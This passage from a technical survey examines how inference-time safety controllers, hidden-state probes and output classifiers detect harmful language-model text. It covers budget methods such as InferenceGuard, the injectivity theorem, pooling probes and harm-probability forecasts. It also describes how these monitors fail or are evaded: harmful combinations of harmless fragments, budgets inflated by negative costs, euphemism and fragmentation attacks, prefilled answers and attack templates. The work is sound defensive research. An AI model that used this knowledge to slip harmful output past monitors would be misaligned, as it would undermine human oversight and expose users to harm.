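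Ji and colleagues tested the method on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset for measuring response safety. A response counted as safe if its total cost stayed within a budget of 10. The share of safe responses rose from 29.5% to 91.0% for Alpaca-7B, a model without safety training, and from 75.9% to 100% for Beaver-7B-v3, which already had such training. The average time per response rose from about one second to 71 seconds for Alpaca and 39 seconds for Beaver. Helpfulness scores from a separate model also rose, so the gain in safety did not come from empty answers. These figures are from the paper's 2025 preprint; the paper appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026.

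The 91% for Alpaca shows how far the search can fall short of the policy in the theorem. The 100% for Beaver is a success at staying within the budget, but the cost model that guides the search is also used to judge which responses are safe. If it assigns a low cost to a harmful response, the test counts that response as a success.

The reported average costs with the critic are −1.01 for Alpaca and −2.94 for Beaver, so some costs must be negative, although the theory assumes none are. Harmless text can then add to the budget. Ignoring the discount, twenty polite tokens at −1 each would raise a budget from 10 to 30, and a harmful passage with a cost of 25 would then stay within it.

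A record prevents harm only if the controller can act on it in time. Ji and colleagues tried adding the remaining budget to two earlier methods, ARGS and RE-Control, which choose one token at a time, and found that it did not help. The budget did not affect the choice of token until it ran out, and by then the text could no longer be made safe. InferenceGuard therefore compares whole blocks of tokens.

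### What a sum of costs cannot express

Suppose first that every token has a fixed cost, whatever comes before it. Let fact a cost α and fact b cost β, and ignore the discount and the cost of the end token. The texts "a, a, end" and "b, b, end" are harmless, since each contains only one of the facts. For both to be within the budget d, we need 2α ≤ d and 2β ≤ d. Averaging these inequalities gives α + β ≤ d, so the harmful text "a, b, end" is also within the budget. No choice of costs or budget avoids this. With a discount γ, the conditions become α(1 + γ) ≤ d and β(1 + γ) ≤ d, which imply α + γβ ≤ d, so the harmful text is still within the budget.

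The sum fails because it counts a second mention of the same fact as if it were the first mention of a new one. The four-valued record distinguishes the two cases with 2 bits. The budget is a real number that could in principle store far more, so the problem is what it records.

Fixed, non-negative costs also cannot represent harm that comes from omitting a warning. Adding the warning can only raise the total cost or leave it unchanged, so any budget that allows the text with the warning also allows it without.

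InferenceGuard allows the cost of a token to depend on the prompt and on everything the model has already written. A cost function could assign b zero cost in a text without a, and a cost above the whole budget after a. It could likewise assign a cost to the end token when a warning is missing. With such costs, a budget can express any harm that has a bad prefix. However, the cost function itself then has to detect the harmful combination, and subtracting the cost from the budget does not help with that detection.

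The memory counts above do not apply to such a design, because they assume that each update uses only the record and the next token. If the update can reread the entire text, one bit recording whether the text has become harmful is enough, but computing that bit is the original problem.

The published results do not show whether InferenceGuard's cost model detects harmful combinations of harmless parts. The paper's example prompts are openly harmful requests, such as how to launch a cyberattack on a financial institution. *Calibrating Inference Time Alignment with Sequence-level Risk Accumulation*, by Tan, Dong and colleagues, also adds up risk over a whole sequence, to resist attacks while refusing fewer harmless requests. A total risk score can detect a harmful combination only if the individual scores already depend on the earlier text.

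### Keeping the record correct

The reply is mathematically correct. Whether a harm is a property of single states or of whole traces depends on what we include in the state, and we can always include enough to make it a property of single states. The claim that no per-state constraint can catch a given harm is therefore incomplete unless we specify what the state includes.

The reply is less helpful to someone who has to build the controller. In the toy example each fact is a single token, so updating the record takes one comparison. A real text can give the address as "12 Mill Lane" or as "the last house before the bridge". It can give the week as a pair of dates or through a remark that the cat-sitter starts on Monday and stays until the owners land. The update has to map these wordings to the same two facts. It also has to combine clues from different sentences, so it needs some memory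 of partly stated facts, which the count of four values leaves out.

A designer can choose how to divide the work of detecting harmful text between the update and the constraint. If the record is the whole text, the update only appends a token, and the constraint has to classify the text as harmful or not. If the record is as small as possible, the constraint only forbids a single value, and the update has to identify which words express which fact. Either way, some component must interpret the text well enough to recognise a paraphrase.

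Mistakes in updating the record also persist. If the controller misses the address when it appears, the record stays at "neither", and the controller later allows the dates. If it recognises each fragment 90% of the time, each fragment appears once, and misses are independent, it catches 81% of texts in which two facts are harmful together, but only about 35% of texts that are harmful only when ten fragments are combined. False alarms persist too, because a record that wrongly contains the address will block harmless dates for the rest of the text.

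Someone also has to decide which fragments to track. This is easy in the house example, because the two facts that make up the harm are given. For a broad category such as dangerous technical advice, nobody has a complete list of the fragments or of the combinations that matter. A record kept for one run also misses any fragment that a different model instance has written.

The methods that confine hidden states to a safe set do not keep a separate record of this kind. They may not need one if the hidden state already contains the information, because a variable is unnecessary when the rest of the state determines its value. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022), which studies the remaining-budget variable in reinforcement learning, acknowledges that some problems do not need the added variable, but notes that "this can be said about any state in the environment".

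To track facts a and b, a hidden state would have to encode whether the text so far contains neither fact, only a, only b, or both. It would have to do this for every wording, even many tokens after the facts appeared. This information takes only two bits, so a vector of 768 numbers probably has room for it. But a model is trained to predict the next token, and that task doesn't guarantee that its hidden states keep these two bits.

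## Finding out what a model's hidden states record of the text so far

A theorem suggests that the hidden states do keep those two bits. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that a transformer is almost certainly injective, meaning that different prompts always produce different final hidden states. The vector after a text with both the address and the dates must then differ from the vector after a text with only the dates. This doesn't guarantee that a classifier can tell which text a vector came from.

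### The injectivity theorem

The theorem concerns a transformer with a finite vocabulary and a maximum context length. All its components must be real-analytic, which means that a convergent power series describes them near every point. The exponentials in attention and smooth activation functions such as GELU meet this condition. The starting weights must come from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, and training must consist of finitely many steps of gradient descent with step sizes between 0 and 1. Then, with probability one, all prompts s and s′ satisfy

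s ≠ s′ ⟹ r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ),

where θ stands for the trained weights and r(s; θ) for the top-layer hidden state at the last token of s.

The proof takes one pair of prompts at a time. The squared distance between their last states is a real-analytic function of the weights, so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of measure zero. A single choice of weights that gives the two prompts different states rules out the first case. If the prompts differ at the last token, we can choose weights that reduce the last state to that token's embedding and position. If they differ earlier, we can make one attention head attend almost entirely to the first mismatch and copy its token into the last position. The distance is therefore zero only on a set of measure zero, and weights drawn at random from a density land in that set with probability zero.

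There are only finitely many pairs of prompts, so the probability of any collision at the start of training is also zero. A step of gradient descent cannot map a region of positive volume in the space of weights to a set of measure zero, so the probability remains zero after training.

A prompt with a partial response is just a longer sequence, so the theorem covers it too. If every prefix has its own vector, the newest vector determines the whole prefix, so every harm passes the visited-state test and an ideal set C* exists. The methods discussed earlier often work below the top layer, but the result probably holds there too. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) proved that at each layer, either some pair of prompts gets the same vector for every choice of weights, or almost no choice of weights gives any two prompts the same vector.

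Nikolaou and colleagues' experiments agree with the theorem. They sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and Python code and compared the last-token states of every pair, about 5 billion pairs per model. They counted two states as colliding if they were less than 10⁻⁶ apart, and found no collisions in any layer of any model. For Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 at the first layer. At the last layer, they report 0.620 in one place and 1.274 in another, both far above the threshold. In a second experiment, they took the ten prompts with the closest states, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared the results. They again found no collisions, among more than 343 billion pairs per model.

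Two randomly chosen prompts differ in nearly every token, so the first experiment provides little evidence about texts that differ only in one early fact. The second experiment varies the last token, which the last state can most easily reflect. Neither isolates the case that matters for a controller, where the decisive difference is a few words much earlier in the text.

Nikolaou and colleagues also recovered prompts from hidden states. Their algorithm, SipIt, works from left to right, trying tokens at each position until one reproduces the hidden state there. On GPT-2-small it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without an error, in 28 seconds on average. However, it requires the states at all positions of a layer. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) describes SipIt as working from the last token's state, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for that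 case to future work. Without the intermediate states, trial and error would mean testing complete texts, and GPT-2-small has about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of 20 tokens. Even with the states at all positions, the difficulty lies in computing the one correct answer efficiently, as *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes.

### States that differ but are hard to separate

Suppose that each of 1,000 texts is assigned a different whole number from 1 to 1,000, with harmless texts at the odd numbers and harmful texts at the even ones. Neighbouring texts are a full unit apart, yet a rule that calls everything below a single cut-off harmless and everything above it harmful gets at most 501 texts right, and classifying all 1,000 correctly requires 999 cut-offs.

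In the high-dimensional space of hidden states, SaP's flat walls or Tran and colleagues' barrier functions can form far more complicated boundaries than a single cut-off, but the same difficulty remains. The theorem guarantees that C* exists as a set of points but does not limit how intricate a boundary around them must be. A safe set learned from a few thousand examples must also apply to other texts, so it works only if harmful and harmless states form regions that these methods' boundaries can separate.

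Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, "it is not because the information is missing". That is correct in exact arithmetic, but it is little help to someone who relies on the probe, because a controller can act only on information that its classifier finds.

The states of different sequences can also be too close together to tell apart. In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) compared a sequence with the same sequence plus one more copy of its last token. They proved that the two final states become arbitrarily close as the sequence grows, if the effect of the positional encoding fades with distance. In Gemma 7B, the difference between the states neared the limit of machine precision at about 50 repeated digits. It shrank more slowly with varied digits, and a comma after every third digit kept the states well apart.

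This result doesn't contradict the injectivity theorem, which fixes a maximum length and guarantees only that the distance is not exactly zero. It matters for rules about repetition, such as the moderation rule against "repeated" expressions, because the controller may have to tell the fiftieth occurrence from the fifty-first. The result is evidence that collapse can happen, but weaker evidence that it happens often, because most harmful text is not a long run of identical tokens.

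von Strauss measured how close states come in ordinary text, using 100,000 film reviews and web passages and models from the Llama-3 and Qwen families. One of his measures divides the distance between two states by the number of tokens in which the texts differ, then takes the value below which the lowest 1% of pairs fall. This value tended to shrink as the texts grew from 16 to 512 tokens, so the hardest pairs became harder to tell apart.

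He also rounded the stored hidden states to see when they would collide. He found no collisions at the models' normal precision or at 8 bits per number. At 4 bits, 1,713 pairs collided in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues had found no collisions in 4-bit models, but they rounded the weights and left the hidden states at higher precision. Someone who compresses hidden states before a monitor reads them should therefore test for collisions again.

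### Models with a memory of fixed size

Rounding also limits the theorem in principle. A hidden state of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, which at 16 bits each can form at most 2^65,536 different vectors. The model's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, or about 17 bits per token, so there are more texts of 3,900 tokens than possible vectors, and some of those texts must share a final state. The theorem can rule this out only because it assumes the numbers are exact.

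Nearly all texts of 3,900 tokens are gibberish, so the count doesn't show that any two meaningful texts collide. The count matters more for recurrent networks and state-space models, which carry a fixed-size state from token to token and keep no cache of earlier positions. A state of b bits can distinguish at most 2^b histories. If two histories lead to the same state, the model can't tell them apart, whatever text follows. A transformer's newest hidden state also has a fixed size, but later positions can use the cache to attend to an early fact that the newest state has lost.

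A rule that reads only the b-bit state of a recurrent model can be exact only if the harm has at most 2^b classes of equivalent prefixes. This condition is usually easy to meet, because even harms with many fragments need few bits of memory. Whether the state contains those bits depends much more on what the model learned to store during training than on the size of the state.

### How much text one state gives back

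One way to test what a hidden state records is to train a second model to reconstruct the text from that single vector. In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) converted the last-token state of one language model into a few input vectors for another, which then reconstructed the text. On 16-token Wikipedia passages, this recovered roughly half of the tokens. Word-overlap scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.64 across four models, using the best layer of each.

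An AI judge also compared the reconstructions with the originals on a scale from 0 to 1. Topic scored between 0.86 and 0.92, while key entities such as names scored between 0.64 and 0.75. In longer passages of up to 256 tokens, the reconstructions lost more of the exact wording but kept the general meaning relatively well. Losing these details matters for harmful combinations. A state that records "a house whose owners are travelling" has the right topic, but the harm depends on the exact address and week.

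Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, recovered much less of the text from small models with contexts of 512 tokens. He froze each model and trained a decoder to reproduce the whole text from the model's last hidden state. The decoder identified 5.0% of the tokens for a transformer trained to predict the next token and 4.7% for an untrained one. When he trained the same kind of transformer to reproduce its input instead, the figure rose to 43.3%, so the state can hold more of the text than it does after next-token training. Badger's explanation is that predicting the next token usually requires only a few earlier ones.

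These experiments try to recover every token, which is far more than a safety check needs. The house example requires only two bits, and a decoder can fail to find information that is present. The fact that an owner is away may also affect what comes next in the text, in which case keeping it would help the model predict that text. A poor reconstruction therefore leaves open whether the hidden states record those two bits, and a direct test has to check for the particular distinction that makes the text harmful.

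### Pairs that differ only in the description of a tool

In *Agent Safety from Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) ran such a test on agents, which are language models that call external tools such as databases or payment systems. A tool call can be harmful even if no message in the exchange looks harmful. In their example, a user asks an agent to check an invoice, and the agent pays it. The vendor and the amount are right, but the user authorised only a review.

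The experiment uses pairs of recorded agent runs selected from TraceSafe, a collection of safe and unsafe runs. Within each pair, the messages and the final action are byte-for-byte identical. The runs differ only in the schema of the tool the agent calls, which is the written description of what the tool does and what inputs it takes. One version of the schema lacks information that the other has, and this makes the same call safe in one run and unsafe in the other. A classifier that looks only at the call therefore cannot do better than chance.

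For each pair, Jiao and Anderson checked whether the unsafe run received the higher score. They call the share of correctly ordered pairs rank accuracy, and guessing gives 0.5. They first tried three guard models, which are language models trained to label content as safe or unsafe. The guards' own scores gave a rank accuracy at or below 0.5 on these pairs, but above 0.7 on pairs that differed in openly harmful content.

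At each layer, they then subtracted the average last-token hidden state of the safe runs from that of the unsafe runs to get a direction in the space of hidden states. They scored each run by how far its state lay along a direction computed from other pairs. Rank accuracy reached 0.94 in the guards and 0.98 in the general-purpose models from which such guards are built. It was highest in the middle layers and declined towards the top, where a guard produces its label.

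As a control, Jiao and Anderson made the same edit to the schema of a tool that the agent never calls, which leaves the action as safe as before. Rank accuracy fell to near chance. The direction therefore responds to the combination of an altered schema and a call to that tool, not just to missing text in a schema. This is the best evidence here that one hidden state can record the kind of relation between distant parts of a text that may make it harmful.

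High rank accuracy is weaker evidence that a safe set would catch the harm, because rank accuracy compares the two runs in each pair, while a safe set applies one threshold to all runs. Suppose the safe and unsafe runs in 100 pairs score 1 and 2, 11 and 12, 21 and 22, and so on. Rank accuracy is perfect, but no single threshold classifies more than 101 of the 200 runs correctly.

Jiao and Anderson also built a classifier, TACIT, which does use a common threshold. They report macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and gives the safe and unsafe classes equal weight. The best version on Qwen3-4B, which combines several layers, averaged 86.2 over six collections of agent runs, compared with 80.7 for a plain linear probe and 62.3 for the strongest guard.

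In that comparison, the training data included other runs from the same six collections. Leaving each collection out of training in turn lowered the average from 86.2 to 65.7, compared with 61.1 for the strongest guard. The score fell from 97.0 to 89.4 on R-Judge, but from 86.5 to 48.3 on TraceSafe, the source of the matched tool pairs. The hidden states were the same and only the classifier's training examples had changed, so a state may record a harmful relation that a safe set trained on other harms does not detect.

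A possible reason is that the direction for unsafe tool use was nearly at right angles to the one for openly harmful content, and each was worse at ordering the other's pairs. When pairs of the same kind were split in half, the directions computed from each half agreed closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.81 in Qwen and 0.87 in Llama, so the difference between the two directions was not just noise. A safe set that blocks movement along the direction for openly harmful content could therefore leave movement along the direction for unsafe tool use almost unrestricted.

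### Three ways to read the same prompt

Everything so far concerns the last state, but a monitor could also use the states at earlier positions. Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, compared three ways of doing this in three models. The aim was to detect harmful requests while the model was still processing the prompt. Doda used probes trained only on plain requests, harmful and harmless, and tested them on harmful requests embedded in other text. He measured false alarms on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones.

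- **Final state.** The probe scores only the state at the last token of the prompt.
- **Any position.** The same probe scores the state at every token, and the monitor uses the highest score.
- **Path.** A statistical model scores the sequence of states as a whole.

For the path reading, Doda compressed each state to 64 numbers and fitted hidden Markov models. Such a model treats a sequence as the output of a process that is always in one of a few unobserved conditions and switches between them with fixed probabilities. He fitted one model with two conditions to harmful prompts and another to harmless ones. A new prompt with compressed states z₁, …, z_T receives the score

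s = (1/T) · [log p_harm(z₁, …, z_T) − log p_benign(z₁, …, z_T)],

which is high if the harmful model explains the sequence better. He set the threshold on the plain training prompts.

| Share of prompts flagged | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final state, plain harmful requests | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Final state, embedded harmful requests | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
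| Final state, harmless prompts | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |
| Any position, embedded harmful requests | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Any position, harmless prompts | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Path, embedded harmful requests | 98.1% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| Path, harmless prompts | 9.5% | 15.0% | 6.0% |

The final-state probe missed requests that it had detected when they stood alone. Widening its inner layer from 64 to 1,024 units raised detection from 72.2% to 78.0% in Llama, hardly changed it in Mistral, and lowered it to 55.7% in OLMo3. Among the missed prompts, Doda could locate the original request in 87 cases for Llama, 65 for Mistral and 127 for OLMo3. In all of these cases, the same probe gave a high score at the request itself and a low one at the end of the prompt.

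The any-position reading matches the claim under examination, because keeping every state in the safe set is the same as keeping the highest score below the threshold. No harmless test prompt would have passed with this probe. There is little room to raise the threshold in Llama, where the highest score in a harmless prompt averaged 0.998 out of 1.

This shows that one probe failed, not that all per-state constraints would. Doda's probe was trained only on final states, so its scores at other positions were extrapolations, and XSTest is a deliberately difficult set. But false alarms would accumulate even with a better probe. If each state of a harmless text had a 0.1% chance of landing outside the safe set, independently of the others, 63% of harmless texts with 1,000 tokens would trigger an alarm, as would almost all harmless texts with 10,000 tokens.

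The path reading did much better on both counts. It flagged 236 of the 250 embedded requests that the final-state probe had missed in Llama, 106 of 118 in Mistral and 310 of 328 in OLMo3. It can do this because it retains information about earlier tokens. A program can update both hidden Markov models token by token, storing only each model's current probabilities for the unobserved condition, a running total for each model and the number of tokens. These few numbers are a history variable computed from hidden states instead of words.

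The harmful requests were embedded in surrounding text and the harmless XSTest prompts were not, so the path model may have responded partly to the length or style of that text. Testing harmless requests embedded in the same text would have shown how much. Doda's single-author workshop paper presents the path model as a diagnostic, not a detector ready for use, and lists tests that control for length as future work.

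### Combining states before scoring them

Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, had much more success with a maximum over positions. They studied seven models that write out their reasoning before they answer, and tried to predict from the hidden states whether the answer would be harmful. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 50%. Across all models and training sets, the average AUROC was 72.0% for probes that read only the last token, 91.3% for probes that took an average over positions, and 92.5% for probes that took a maximum.

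Doda computed a score at each position and kept the highest, whereas Chrabąszcz and colleagues take the maximum before scoring. They transform each hidden state into a vector z_t, take the maximum of each component across positions, and compute a single score from the results. They also train the probe with this step included, so it learns from harmless texts which high values to disregard.

Taking the maximum first allows the probe to combine facts from different positions. Suppose one component is 1 at a token that completes the address and 0 elsewhere, and another does the same for the dates. A text with only the address has the maximum (1, 0), however often it repeats the address. A text with only the dates has (0, 1), and a text with both has (1, 1). A probe that adds the two components and flags totals above 1.5 therefore flags exactly the harmful texts. If the probe scored each position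 separately, and the states held no other information, it would receive (1, 0) at some positions and (0, 1) at others, but never (1, 1).

The running maximum is also a history variable, since

m_t = max(m_{t−1}, z_t), component by component,

uses only the previous record and the newest state. In the example it reproduces the four-valued record from the previous section. It cannot record order, however. A warning before the recommendation of a medicine and a warning after it leave the same maximum, unless the hidden states at those tokens already reflect which came first. Nor can a component fall again once it has risen, so a correction has to show up in a component of its own.

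Averages have a different weakness in long texts, where each token counts for less. One token contributes a hundredth of the average in a text of 100 tokens and a ten-thousandth in a text of 10,000. Chrabąszcz and colleagues observed that the averaged signal becomes less responsive as the reasoning gets longer. The last-token score fluctuated too much, changing by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next on a scale from 0 to 1.

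The last-token probe performed poorly partly because of its training data. When it was trained on the models' own reasoning, its average over the seven models rose to 85.5%, compared with 96.0% for the maximum. The gap is still considerable, but the improvement suggests that the last state contains more information than a badly matched probe can extract. The experiments cover reasoning about single prompts, so they don't show how either kind of pooling would perform when two relevant facts are in different parts of a very long document.

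### A check with matched pairs

One can test whether a model's hidden states contain the necessary history by using texts that differ only in an earlier part. Ordinary collections of harmful and harmless texts are unsuitable because the two kinds of text also differ in topic and vocabulary, and a classifier can do well on those differences alone.

For the house example, we need four versions of each text. One contains the address and the dates, one only the address, one only the dates, and one neither. Neutral passages of the same length replace what is missing, and all four versions end with the same closing passage. If we used only a pair with and without the address, a classifier that recognises addresses would separate them. With all four versions, a classifier that reacts to either fact alone will produce false alarms.

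The next step is to run the model on all versions, collect the hidden states at the layer where the controller would act, and train three classifiers on the same examples: one on the final state, one on the states at every position and one on the path. Each should use a single threshold for all texts, since ordering the texts correctly within each pair is not enough to define a safe set. The test texts should state the facts in wordings absent from the training texts. Varying the length of the passage between the two facts, and between the second fact and the end, from perhaps ten tokens to several thousand also helps. A control edit like Jiao and Anderson's can replace the address with that of a house whose owners are at home. The text then still contains an address and dates, but the dates no longer apply to that address.

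If the final-state classifier separates the versions at every distance and in new wordings, the hidden state contains the record for this harm, and a constraint on the newest state has a good chance of working. If it fails where the path classifier succeeds, the information was present at some point but is no longer in the final state in a usable form, so the controller needs to keep its own record. The any-position classifier can succeed only if the states at or after the second fact also reflect the first. If it flags the versions with a single fact, its rule is stricter than the harm requires.

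If all three fail, a more powerful classifier might still find the information, but there are no longer grounds for saying that a safe set with that kind of boundary will catch the harm. If one succeeds, the result applies only to the harm tested, as the drop on TraceSafe illustrates.

Writing the texts by hand takes work, but it allows an exact label at every token for whether both facts have appeared. Most safety datasets give one label to a whole response.

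## Labelling partial texts when only whole responses are labelled

To learn a boundary between safe and unsafe hidden states, a classifier needs a label for every state in its training data. When each response has only one label for the whole text, whoever trains the classifier has to derive hundreds of state labels from it, and the method they use determines what the classifier learns.

### Copying one label to every token

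Tran and colleagues follow the usual procedure. They run the language model on each query and response, collect the hidden state at every response token, and use each state as a training example with the label of the whole response. In a harmful response, even the state after an opening word such as "The" is labelled unsafe, although nobody has marked where the harm is. *Predict, Don't React* criticises this kind of labelling for marking such generic openings as unsafe.

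Suppose 100 responses to one prompt share their opening words, and 30 of them are harmful and 70 harmless. Later tokens do not change earlier hidden states, so the state at the end of the opening is the same vector in all 100. The training data then contain this vector 30 times as unsafe and 70 times as safe, and no classifier can match every label.

If the classifier outputs a probability of harm p and training minimises cross-entropy, the usual loss for probabilities, its loss on these examples is

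−30 log p − 70 log(1 − p).

This is smallest where 30/p = 70/(1 − p), which gives p = 0.3. That is a correct forecast, because 30% of the responses with this opening end up harmful. But it depends on how the responses continue as well as on the opening, since the same words and the same vector precede both outcomes.

Tran and colleagues use a different loss, which produces a verdict instead of a forecast. Take a single barrier function b, which should be at least 0 on safe states and at most −ε on unsafe ones, where ε is a margin. With a weight λ on the unsafe examples, the loss at the shared vector is

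70 · max(0, −b) + 30λ · max(0, b + ε).

Between −ε and 0, raising b by one unit lowers the first term by 70 and raises the second by 30λ. If λ is below 7/3, the minimum is at b = 0, inside the safe set. If λ is above 7/3, the minimum is at b = −ε, outside it. More generally, the vector is outside the safe set when the share of harmful responses exceeds 1/(1 + λ). For states like this one, the learned safe set is therefore a forecast with a threshold set by λ.

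### The harm probability of a prefix

It is better to define the forecast explicitly as the harm probability H(x), the probability that the finished text will be harmful if the model continues sampling from a prefix x. Each prefix has its own value, even when a judge can only label finished texts.

The text has to continue with some token v, so the law of total probability gives

H(x) = Σ_v P(v | x) · H(xv),

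where P(v | x) is the model's probability for v and xv is the prefix with v appended. The expected next value therefore equals the present value. Mathematicians call such a quantity a martingale, after the fair game in which a gambler's expected fortune after the next bet equals the present one. Once the text is finished, nothing is left to chance, and H is 1 if the text is harmful and 0 if it is harmless.

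In the house example, suppose the model mentions the address in 10% of its texts. In 10% of those, it then gives the week the owners are away, and it never gives the week first. H starts at 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, rises to 0.1 if the address appears, and rises to 1 if the week follows. If the text ends without both facts, H is 0. At each step, H equals the average of the values it can take later, weighted by their probabilities. Before the address, that average is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.01, and after the address it is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1.

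### How many texts can raise an alarm

Suppose a monitor computes H after every token and raises an alarm the first time H reaches 0.5. Every harmful text triggers the alarm, because H reaches 1 by the end token.

The number of false alarms also has a limit. Let A be the share of all texts that raise an alarm, and suppose the monitor only records alarms and lets the model continue. H is at least 0.5 when an alarm sounds, so at least half of the texts with an alarm turn out harmful. Harmful texts therefore make up at least A/2 of all texts. If the average starting value of H is 0.01, then 1% of all texts are harmful, so A is at most 2%. At most half of the texts with an alarm are harmless, so false alarms occur on at most 1% of all texts.

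For an alarm at threshold c, the same argument gives A ≤ (average starting value)/c, which is a case of Ville's inequality.

| Alarm threshold | Texts that raise an alarm, at most | Harmless texts with an alarm, as a share of all texts, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 1% |
| 0.9 | 1.1% | 0.1% |

The house example reaches the limit in the first row. With a threshold of 0.1, the alarm sounds when the address appears, which happens in 10% of texts, and nine out of ten of these never include the week. With a threshold of 0.5, the alarm sounds only when the week appears, which happens in 1% of texts, all of them harmful.

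The bound does not depend on the length of the text. This is an advantage over a classifier that makes independent errors, whose false alarms accumulate with every token. The bound also covers every kind of harm, including combinations and omissions. If a monitor could compute H, it could catch all of them by comparing H with a single threshold.

### When the bound fails

The bound requires exact probabilities. If an estimate stays at 0.4 through the end of a harmful text, the monitor misses it. Estimates can also be wrong because the proportion of harmful texts differs between the training data and actual use. About 32% of the responses that Li and colleagues first collected for their dataset were harmful. Suppose a classifier correctly learns from this mixture that a certain opening leads to harm 30% of the time. If only 1% of responses in use are harmful, but harmful and harmless responses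 otherwise resemble those in the training data, the probability for the same opening is about 0.9%. The classifier would still estimate 0.3, which would set off an alarm set at 0.2.

H must also be a function of the whole prefix. The end token is the same after every text, and the probability of harm given that token alone is 0.01. A monitor that reads only the latest token therefore raises no alarm at the end, even when the text contains both facts. The newest hidden state may contain enough information to compute H, as the injectivity theorem suggests, but a classifier still has to extract that information.

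Tests of deployed classifiers show that they can miss harmful text when they lack context. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who told a model to refer to chemicals as "food flavorings", so that the output looked harmless when read alone. Others scattered a forbidden question through the functions of a computer program and asked the model to reassemble it. The Anthropic researchers replaced separate input and output classifiers with a single classifier that reads the output together with the input. The rate of serious successful attacks roughly halved, from 13 in 695,000 queries to 2 in 226,000, though the size of the improvement is uncertain because the second test had only two successes. The new classifier also increased computation by 50%.

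Finally, the model must continue sampling normally. A user who writes the first words of the model's answer can choose words that raise H at every step. A controller that changes hidden states also changes the probabilities of the next tokens, so the old values of H no longer apply to the resulting text. Attackers can also raise the starting value of H through their choice of prompt. For prompts that start at 0.9, the bound for a threshold of 0.5 is 180%, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 100%.

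### Estimating harm probability by exploring continuations

The most direct way to estimate H is to sample several completions of the prefix and judge them. *Predict, Don't React* used this method to train its monitor, StreamGuard. It sampled 16 continuations of each selected prefix, four from each of four models. A judge model scored the completed responses, and the average score became the prefix's training target. When the prefix was the whole response, the target was the response-level label.

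Copying the final label to each prefix is a cruder version of the same method, because each finished response is a single sample of how the prefix could continue. If many responses share a prefix and the classifier outputs probabilities, the copied labels average to the right forecast, as in the example with 30 and 70. The problems with copying are therefore that the labels are noisy when few responses share a prefix, and that the forecast can be mistaken for a property of the hidden state itself.

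Sixteen continuations give only a rough estimate. If the true probability of harm is 0.01, all 16 will be harmless 85% of the time. If it is 0.5, the standard error is about 0.125. The continuations also come from a fixed pool of models, so the target is the probability of harm if one of these models finishes the text. That probability may be different for the model that StreamGuard monitors.

Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, calculate how likely a model is to produce something harmful in answer to a prompt it appears to refuse, instead of estimating this by sampling. They build a tree of possible continuations of the prompt, with the model's probabilities on the branches. In the settings they report, they keep at most the two most likely next tokens at each point and stop after eight tokens, which leaves at most 256 continuations. They then add up the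 probabilities of the continuations that a judge model labels harmful. When harm can also occur at intermediate prefixes, they apply the equation for H to this small tree, working backwards and giving each prefix the weighted average of the values one token later.

They tested four models on 100 harmful requests. With greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely token, none of the models gave a harmful answer. The harmful continuations still had a total probability of 0.211 for Mistral-7B, 0.004 for each of two Qwen models and 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B. H therefore depends on both the model and how tokens are chosen, and a refusal under greedy decoding gives little information about the value of H under random sampling.

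Rewording the requests with 18 standard attack templates raised the probabilities considerably. The highest probability across the templates was about 0.91 for the Qwen models, 0.78 for Mistral and 0.14 for Llama.

Eight tokens are rarely a complete answer, so the judge has to predict how the text will continue. To check the results, Kapoor and colleagues took 540 combinations of request and template, sampled 100 complete answers to each from every model, and had a different classifier judge them. The rank correlation between the tree's value and the observed rate of harm was between 0.53 and 0.73. For each request, choosing the template with the highest tree value produced 2.6 to 7.4 times as many harmful answers as choosing a template at random. The method therefore ranks prompts fairly well, but it does not provide the exact probabilities that the alarm bound requires. A tree eight tokens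 deep also cannot capture harm that depends on a second fact three paragraphs later.

### Forecasting the whole response from its first token

A trained classifier can forecast with less compute than a tree because it only reads states the model has already computed. In *ForeSight*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) try to use the hidden states just after a response's first token to predict whether the response will be harmful.

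Wang and colleagues had two models answer prompts from five safety benchmarks, and three judge models labelled each complete answer. At each layer, a linear classifier picked out the components of the hidden state that best predicted the label. They then grouped components that rose and fell together, averaged each group, and fed the averages from all layers to a small neural network. In one test, this reduced 92,160 numbers to 648 and improved the predictions.

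On Llama-3.1-8B, ForeSight's F1 score ranged from 64 to 79 across the benchmarks. On HarmEval, where 159 of 428 usable answers were harmful, it classified 79% of the test answers correctly. ForeSight's highest score in the main comparison, an F1 of 83 on HarmEval with Qwen3-8B, is much weaker evidence. The judges agreed that an answer was harmful in only 9 of 467 cases, and the published figures match a test set of 94 answers with only one harmful answer, which ForeSight would have caught while raising one false alarm.

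The labels leave out some cases that matter for harmful combinations. Wang and colleagues kept an answer only if all three judges agreed on it, which removed about a quarter of Llama's answers. The judges were also given the answer without the prompt, so they could not identify an answer like "Yes, double the amount" as dangerous when the question was about medicine.

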